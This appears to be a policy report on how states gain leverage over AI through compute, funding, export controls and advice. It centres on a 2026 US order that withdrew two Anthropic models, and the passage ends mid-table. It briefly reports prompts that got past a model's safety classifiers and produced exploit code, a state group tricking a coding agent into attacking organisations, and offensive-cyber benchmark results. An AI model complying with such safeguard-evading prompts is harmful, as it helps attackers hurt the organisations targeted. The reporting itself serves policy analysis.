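# What gives a state influence over AI: compute, research funding and security compared with advisory governance

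## What gives a state influence over AI

Governments try to steer artificial intelligence (AI) by building capacity, giving advice and passing laws. Capacity means computing power, publicly funded research, secure systems and expert staff. Advice, also called advisory governance, covers expert panels, international declarations, guidance and voluntary commitments (public promises by companies that no court or regulator enforces). Laws bind the companies within a state's reach, but how far they bind anyone else is disputed.

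Influence, or leverage, is the ability to make a developer or another government act differently than it otherwise would. A developer is the company that trains an AI model and decides who may use it. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the countries that control such models producer states. In practice, these are the United States and China. Every other country is, to varying degrees, a dependent state, which uses frontier models that fall under another state's jurisdiction.

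### From chips to answers

Making a frontier model starts with specialised chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States and Huawei in China design the leading ones. Contract factories, mainly those of TSMC in Taiwan, make the chips for designers such as Nvidia. The developer, or a cloud company that rents machines to it, installs tens of thousands of these chips in a data centre with a very large electricity supply. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Nvidia chips by December 2025. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

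During training, chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training runs are usually measured by their total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A US rule issued in January 2025 set its threshold for controlling the export of weights at 10^26 FLOP, but the next administration rescinded the rule before its main duties took effect.

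A model's finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, after which nobody, including the developer, can withdraw the open-weight model. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers or a cloud company's, and users reach the model over the internet. According to the consultancy BCG, a chatbot application passes the user's question to the model, and a cloud service running on chips in a data centre hosts the model and returns the answer.

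*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, compares training to writing a book and inference (running the finished model) to printing copies. The comparison fits the costs, since training is one large expense and the cost of inference grows with use. But a reader keeps a printed book, while a user of a closed model needs a new computation for every answer, so a country cannot stockpile access as it does oil. The developer, the cloud company, or a government with authority over either can stop the service.

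### Where a state can intervene

A state's most direct influence over AI comes from legal authority over the developer. A government can order a company on its territory to change a model or stop supplying it, as the United States did in June 2026, when an export control order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer in the world. Export controls legally require a supplier to get a government licence before providing a product or technology to foreigners. Few states have this power because few host a frontier developer. China is the other one that does, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect that it could restrict future models from its own firms.

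A state without such a developer may still own chips or have them on its soil. Public compute is computing power that a state pays for and allocates to researchers, firms or public bodies, and it gives the state a say over who trains and runs models on those machines. Hosting private data centres gives a state less influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a host can tax the operator, enforce rules on where data may be stored, and require work with local partners. They also suggest that a country with even a single-digit share of world capacity could do real harm if it could credibly take that capacity offline, much as oil exporters do. That seems optimistic for most hosts, because a government that switched off a foreign company's data centre would struggle to attract another.

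A large market gives a state influence because companies want to keep their customers there. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, accepts that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies, but describes regulation without independent capability as "dependence management".

By one estimate, a government that can shorten the queue for a grid connection has more to bargain with than one that offers a tax break. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over a twelve-year life. For an American site worth roughly $10 billion over that period, a one-year delay in starting up would cost about $550 million. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing the typical state tax incentives would cost $338 million. The model relies on public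 data and contestable assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge, and its ranking of the factors deserves more trust than any single dollar figure.

Expert staff give a state a different kind of influence. A government team that can find dangerous flaws in a model may receive pre-deployment access, which is permission for an outside tester to examine a model before its public release, in exchange for its help. The developer can end this access unless a law requires it. Persuasion requires the least equipment. Any state can publish evidence, convene other governments and ask companies for promises, though companies can decline.

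### Sole supply: the Netherlands and ASML

A state can also have influence because one of its companies makes something that nobody else makes. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends this kind of specialisation to countries that cannot compete across the whole industry, and its leading example is the Dutch company ASML. ASML is currently the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Makers of the most advanced chips depend on these machines, and the Dutch government decides whether ASML may export them.

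American pressure has strongly influenced how the Dutch government uses that power. In 2019 the government let ASML's licence to export one such machine to China lapse after American officials lobbied against the sale. In 2023, following talks with the United States and Japan, it began requiring export licences for some of ASML's less advanced machines too. Dutch ministers justified this step by citing the Netherlands' own security, and they may well have meant it, but nobody can observe what they would have done without the American requests.

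Washington can act without Dutch consent in some cases because its foreign direct product rules, as Brookings notes, cover some chip-making equipment that companies abroad make with American technology. Dutch control over ASML's exports still obliges the United States to negotiate with a country of 18 million people about chips. But the best-known decisions have gone the way Washington wanted, so they are weak evidence that the Netherlands could use ASML for a purpose that Washington opposed.

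### Who has the chips and the money

Most of the world's AI compute is located in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had around 75 percent of high-performance AI compute in 2025, China 14 percent and the European Union under 5 percent. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) finds a similar US share by measuring the electrical capacity of data centres identified as built for AI. The United States had 9.2 of the 13.8 gigawatts identified worldwide in 2024, or 67 percent, and the paper projects that its share will be 73 percent in 2030. Chinese sites are probably harder to identify from outside, which would inflate the US share in any count of this type.

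Total data centre capacity is less concentrated in the United States than AI compute is. BCG reports that at the end of 2025 the United States had more than 50 gigawatts, China 31 and the European Union 12, but much of that capacity serves ordinary computing. It cites an estimate that the United States has eight times as much compute suitable for AI as China.

A handful of companies own most of the world's AI computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips based on its rated speed. Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. In Epoch AI's quarterly series, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent.

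That last figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. The gap between it and the 14 percent of compute on Chinese soil is not evidence of foreign ownership of Chinese data centres, because the two numbers come from different counts at different dates, one of large clusters and the other of chip sales.

Investment is even more concentrated. Brookings, using Stanford University's AI Index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding. BCG's comparison of capital spending by the largest technology companies is less affected by that omission, and it still shows American companies spending more than six times as much as Chinese ones in 2025, over $400 billion against $63 billion. Brookings expects five American companies to spend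 more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. No public programme outside the United States and China is close to that size.

### Where a data centre stands and who owns it

The figures by location do not fully show which states have control, because international law has two separate grounds for authority. A state may regulate what happens on its soil (the territorial principle) and what its citizens and companies do anywhere (the nationality principle). An American company's data centre in Kenya therefore falls under both Kenyan and American authority, and the two governments may want different things from it.

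In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) gathered public information on 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States and recorded each operator's nationality. American firms ran only 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects with a declared AI purpose, the American share of investment was 56 percent. Firms from the host country accounted for 11 percent of investment across all projects.

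These numbers are rough because the data stop in 2024, project cost stands in for computing capacity, and Richardson and colleagues could not name an operator for more than a third of the money. Their finding about law still holds despite these problems. A claim to authority becomes control only through enforcement power, a company willing to comply, or an agreement between the governments.

The developer that uses the chips may be yet another party. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that other companies own the vast majority of the compute OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A government could therefore have a data center on its territory that is filled with another country's chips and runs the model of a company it has never dealt with.

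Programmes called "sovereign" often have the same structure. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, tracks 185 government-backed AI projects around the world. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 percent since CNAS first published its count in April 2026, based on data to June, though some of these projects may have undisclosed partners.

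### What dependent states should do about it

Advice to the dependent states varies. Some advisers want them to build frontier models themselves, jointly if they cannot do so alone. The essay on the OECD's site argues that because training a model is a fixed cost, several countries can share it and then each run their own copy. It cites CERN and Airbus as precedents, and reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous because it includes researchers who moved to California years ago. The essay also relies on large European computing sites where construction had not begun by June 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

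In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues against building national AI champions. He argues that the most ambitious projects outside the US promise to match American capacity as it was a year earlier, while American companies keep advancing. He thinks a half-successful champion is worse than none because it fails slowly. Ministers who have put a few hundred million into one will be tempted to wait another year, and to protect it by pushing public offices and firms towards inferior tools.

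Leicht would have dependent states import frontier AI under agreements that their governments negotiate, and he sorts the risks by severity. The mildest is that a supplier raises prices or withholds its best version, which states can guard against by not relying on one vendor. A supplier may also ration access when chips are short, in which case contracts with providers in several countries help, as does some compute at home. The most severe risk is that a supplier cuts a country off. Leicht offers only partial protection against this, through a small secure system for national-security uses and a second-rank developer, such as France's Mistral, that allies support as a fallback.

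Woodward and Rogoyski consider how states can govern the AI systems they import. They argue that almost no state can train models at the leaders' pace, but that states can still control where a model runs, what data it handles and who may deploy it. The weakness of importing is that a contract with a company does not bind that company's government. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no contractual remedy.

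Chatham House, a London institute, sets out four routes for middle powers. A state can specialise in one link of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has, or align with a producer state and bargain for good terms, as the United Arab Emirates has. It can also share capability with its neighbours, or hedge by combining suppliers from several countries, as Japan does. Chatham House treats alignment as a bet that one superpower will stay both willing and able to provide access. Specialisation is also risky, because nobody knows which component will be scarce in the 2030s.

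Brookings emphasizes keeping a choice between the two powers. It wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool large training runs and computing infrastructure. It also wants them to buy from one another for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where the supplier's legal home matters more than price. It concedes that Noetra, Japan's flagship project for industrial AI, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips and will therefore remain exposed to American law. It also acknowledges that the whole effort would probably need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national funds could provide tens of billions.

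Another position is that states should rely on shared norms and shared science. This is partly a matter of necessity, since a country with no chips, developers or chokepoint can still sit on a panel, sign a declaration or help write a standard. Supporters also argue that governments are more likely to act on a danger if they agree on the facts about it, and that an international expectation is harder to break quietly than a private understanding. There is some precedent in internet policy, where Woodward and Rogoyski cite scholars who have argued that certain shared infrastructure should be off limits to national interference. Critics answer that a producer state under pressure can ignore an expectation with few consequences. Supporters do not claim that norms compel anyone, so the fair test is whether developers or governments behave differently after the norm exists.

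Much of the disagreement among these camps is about how badly a country fares with the second-best model. Leicht fears that small gaps in capability will decide commercial competition and cyber defence. Brookings thinks that in industry, proprietary data, reliability and legal control matter more than model quality. British and American government institutes published a little evidence on cyber capability in July 2026, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. In the institutes' tests, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. That gap would hurt a defender who had only the open model, but it is small enough that the open model is still a viable fallback, and dangerous in an attacker's hands.

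### How to tell influence from coincidence

To judge whether a state had influence in a particular case, it helps to ask what the state held, what it asked for, what changed that would not have changed anyway, and who could take the influence away.

Documents usually show what a state held and what it asked for. It is much harder to establish whether the state changed the outcome, because that requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For example, Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, and attributes this to a pause in Nvidia's official exports after the United States tightened its controls. BCG describes Beijing also pushing firms towards domestic chips, by requiring state-funded data centres to use only those and refusing to let major firms deploy the American chips that Washington had since allowed.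 American controls may have caused the switch or brought forward one that China intended to make anyway, and the published figures fit both explanations.

Companies' motives also make a state's influence hard to judge. A developer that opens an office or data centre after talks with a minister may already have wanted the country's engineers or electricity. Both sides still have reason to credit the talks, the minister to win votes and the company to gain goodwill. Announcements also make spending hard to measure. CNAS warns that its spending totals combine stated intentions, signed contracts and money already spent, because the underlying documents do not distinguish them.

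A claim that a state influenced a company is more believable if the company resisted at first, if the change cost it money, if competitors outside the state's reach did not make the same change, or if the company went back to its old practice once the pressure stopped. Secret negotiations hide most of this evidence, and a threat the state never carried out may have worked without leaving any record.

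A state could lose its influence over AI to a supplier, a more powerful government or a foreign buyer, or through a change in its own government. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million, and Chatham House now regards the sale as a major strategic loss for Britain. In the United States, a new administration dropped the rule on model weights four months after its publication.

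A state can also weaken its own leverage by using it, or merely by being able to use it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and China built BeiDou.

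## The United States: the June 2026 order that withdrew two AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

### From the executive order to the return of Fable 5

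Ten days earlier the administration had chosen a voluntary approach. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". A developer could then choose to show such a model to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to pick those partners. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

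Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), he put it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) put Fable 5's price at twice that of Anthropic's next most advanced model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity work.

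Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It also said that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic's older models remained available.

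A report by Amazon researchers apparently triggered the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found prompts that got round Fable's safeguards, so that it identified a number of software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. These results call for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product while trying to get the order lifted. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane.

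Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense for an export control, which mainly restricts who receives something, because officials could check a short list of organisations but not the general public.

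Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### What is known about the letter

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter of 12 June, but officials have since confirmed its main content. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick's post of 30 June, in which he withdrew "the controls in the June 12 letter". He added that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer the models, or to release them to foreigners in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later answered questions about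 the letter at a congressional hearing.

The order's exact wording comes from Bloomberg, which obtained a copy of the letter. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes a requirement to obtain a licence before supplying the models to any destination or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions and, Bloomberg reports, threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had described an order to suspend access, while the quoted text requires a licence. These differ in law because a company can apply for a licence, but nobody could have obtained one that evening, so the immediate effect was the same.

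Lutnick's reasons for acting are less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House. At the hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

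### How a licence for exports reached users at home

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main authority over "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, under which an exporter may need a licence because of what the item is, where it is going or who will use it.

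BIS can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, so called because the requirement applies once the bureau has informed the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letters are private and often come before a public rule. BIS can also issue them quickly. Kessler told the hearing that they do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

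The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Act that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation covering items at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

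The fear about foreign intelligence services had some basis. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Still, a regulation about intelligence services in a few countries is an odd basis for a rule covering every foreigner in the world, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for it.

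The letter applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" doctrine. Under this doctrine, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as an export to that person's country, since the person can take the knowledge home. National Law Review (2026) warned business customers that this could also cover foreign employees whose office software automatically sent requests to the models.

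At Anthropic, foreign engineers lost access to models they may have helped to build. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such a ban locks most engineers at leading American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff there are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are American citizens, but the ban probably still affected many people.

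The weakest part of the legal case is the claim that using a model remotely counts as an export. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the weights. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions are still on the bureau's website, according to Mayer Brown. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the bureau lacks that power now.

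Legion, which builds litigation software, sued over the order on 23 June. It had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, and it argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A week later Commerce withdrew the controls.

### The earlier rule on model weights

The Biden administration had tried a more conventional kind of control in January 2025, in its last days. Its "AI diffusion" framework required licences worldwide for exports of advanced chips. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that it also placed new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The threshold for these controls was 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could work out in advance whether the rule covered its model. The text was public, and anyone could comment on it until 15 May 2025.

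That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later the same administration controlled two models far more strictly than the framework would have. The 2025 rule controlled the transfer of model weights, so a foreign customer could still have sent questions to a model on an American server, but the June letter cut off that access too.

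The old rule's threshold used training compute, which is a rough guide to a model's general ability but a poor guide to whether its safeguards work. The dispute over Fable 5 was about its safeguards. A test of hacking skill, like the one Trump ordered on 2 June, measures the danger more directly, but developers can plan more easily for a published threshold than for a classified test.

### What the order achieved

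Within hours of receiving the letter, Anthropic recalled a product that it said served hundreds of millions of people. It argued publicly that the order was unjustified but complied, even though this meant refusing requests and angering customers. OpenAI also changed its plans. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a "short-term step".

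The lasting concessions are harder to measure. Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. It also offered officials earlier access to powerful models, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power for research. Some of this formalised existing practice, since Anthropic and the government had already worked together on pre-deployment testing for nearly two years. The clearest new result is the classifier, which, if Anthropic's tests are right, blocks Fable 5 from doing something that weaker models will also do.

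Developers still do not know what would lead to another order. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what evidence and criteria he had used (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability and whether Commerce had judged them by the same standard. They also asked whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who could decide to restore access.

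In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set up a transparent process based on technical facts.

The government had a reasonable case for acting before it consulted. If the Amazon technique had unlocked the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, two weeks of consultation would have given attackers two weeks to use it. An emergency power is easier to defend when the government explains its decision afterwards, and Commerce could have published its evaluation once the new classifier was in place.

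### Allies and defenders

The order applied equally to allies and to rivals such as China, where Anthropic was not serving users. Users in Britain, Japan and Germany lost access to the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. The exemptions of 26 June helped only American organisations. On 30 June, the day the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about when other partners, at home and abroad, could regain access to Mythos 5.

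The loss matters because attack tools are improving quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. Woodward and Rogoyski, who report the finding, add that a full attempt cost about £65. Defenders want the same ability to find security holes before attackers do.

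For most organisations, losing one model for two and a half weeks was probably an inconvenience, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failures such as unpatched software and default passwords. The order did greater harm to confidence, because governments deciding whether to build a hospital system or a power grid's defences on an American model now know that the US government can withdraw it with a letter they never see.

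### Open-weight models as insurance

Open-weight models are the obvious protection against such a letter, and Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a rush towards them. The day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it, and advertised its "borderless access". A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, an open-weight family from China's Alibaba. Japan's Sakana promoted a new model as free from the risk of export controls, though Graylin and Rosenwasser do not say whether its weights are open.

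They conclude that none of this was a coincidence. That is plausible for the advertising but unlikely for the models, because a competitive model takes much longer than a day to build. The order also gave buyers a new reason to switch to Chinese models, but many were already switching. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024, and roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and price explains much of it. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, who can change models far more easily than a ministry can.

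Open models are better insurance the less they lag behind closed ones. The best public evidence on their hacking ability is an assessment of Kimi K3 that Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published on 23 July. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish by 27 July.

One test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. However, it never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the target machine. The most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

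The other test was the simulated corporate network that Kimi K3 seldom completed. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models.

The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full ability, so the results are less useful to a foreign buyer. A bank abroad that pays for Fable 5 gets it with the classifiers running, and Anthropic passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. For defensive work that resembles hacking, the gap between Kimi K3 and what the bank can buy may therefore be smaller than in the test results.

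Attackers get the same protection against losing access. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and nobody can add a classifier to every copy of a published model. This weakens the case for the June order, because Washington cut foreigners off from a well-guarded model about six weeks before a less guarded one was due to become available to anyone. Some case for the order remains, because the closed models were still far ahead on the hardest tasks in July, and delaying an attacker's access to them has some value.

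Running a model this large is also expensive. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. A government that wants to use it as a fallback needs the chips, the staff and a tested installation before it loses access to a better model. That government also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights, which Beijing could stop.

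### The Pentagon as a customer

Months before the June order, another part of the US government had tried to use its purchases from Anthropic to change the company's behaviour. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

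Anthropic agreed to give up most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts as undisputed. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions and could not see how the military used the model.

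On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

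The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI had its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under a law that Congress wrote to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military computer systems. Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures early in the case. On 27 August she ruled them unlawful, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand and gone beyond what the law allowed.

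The government's justification was a four-page memorandum that warned of backdoors and sabotage, but Anthropic showed that it has no access to its models once the military is running them. Lin also noted that the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic a day after the designation to say "we are very close" to a contract.

Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. At the end of August, the federal appeals court in Washington had not yet decided a separate case about a different rule that the Pentagon has used for the same purpose.

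As an ordinary customer, the Pentagon did fairly well. It persuaded Anthropic to drop most of its limits and found another supplier when the company kept the last two. Threats did not change Anthropic's position on those two, even though its evidence was that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The Pentagon's buying power worked only on the limits that mattered less to Anthropic than the sale, and the courts stopped the government from punishing the company to get more.

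Anthropic complied with the Commerce Department's June order at once. Hegseth had needed the company to sign a contract, but Lutnick needed only its compliance, and refusing could have been a crime. Just Security reported speculation that the order was a further attack on Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Commerce lifted the order within three weeks, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release of its own, which suggests that officials had real concerns about hacking. But the order targeted a company that the administration was already fighting in court, and officials' silence about the evidence made the suspicion hard to dismiss.

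The court case also shows that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model that it has delivered to the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon's access to a closed model is therefore almost as secure as it would be with an open-weight one. Another government could ask for the same arrangement, but it would need the developer's agreement and probably an American export licence for the weights.

### Federal review since June

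Federal review is still formally voluntary, but developers now know that the government may restrict their models if they decline it. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He expected more rules on releases but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

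Agencies had until 1 August to finish the classified hacking test and the voluntary framework. Under the executive order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, and officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Spencer Fane's lawyers expect the threshold for covered models to determine how often Commerce steps in as it did in June. They also see release to approved partners first, as with GPT-5.6, quietly becoming normal. In September, six large technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is also voluntary. Of these tools, only the export control letter has taken a model off the market.

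## Britain, India and the European Union: publicly funded compute

A government can use an open-weight model as a fallback only if it has chips to run it on. Britain, India and the European Union were paying for such chips before the June order, mainly to help their own researchers and companies. British ministers also expect influence in return, writing in the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) that countries able to build and direct world-class compute "will shape the future of AI, not just consume it".

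### Britain's AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives British researchers and smaller companies free time on two supercomputers. The larger one, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, formally opened in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the government's guidance page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026). Each GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the same generation as Nvidia's H100, which is why an earlier government notice, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), lists the machine as having 5,444 H100s. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs.

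The first phase of the AI Research Resource (AIRR) cost £250 million, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). The government has since promised more than £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced £36 million for the Cambridge site. It promised a sixfold increase in computing power there from that spring, using AMD chips, in *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*.

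On 8 June 2026, four days before Washington's letter to Anthropic, the British government published a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, which Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) treated as a sovereign compute strategy. The plan sets aside £750 million for a new national AI supercomputer, according to DSIT's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. Of that, £400 million will be spent on chips, including £150 million that the government promises in advance to start-ups and British designers with novel products. The supercomputer should open in 2030.

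British politics can change a lot in four years. In 2024 Labour shelved a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh, arguing that the previous government had never funded it, and revived the project a year later. Keir Starmer, who announced the June strategy, had left office by September.

### Who gets time on the machines

Projects must take place in the United Kingdom and aim to benefit the country. AIRR awards compute in GPU hours (a GPU hour is one GPU working for one hour), and applicants choose a route according to how many they need.

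| Route | Who can apply | GPU hours per project |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users at universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 over three months |
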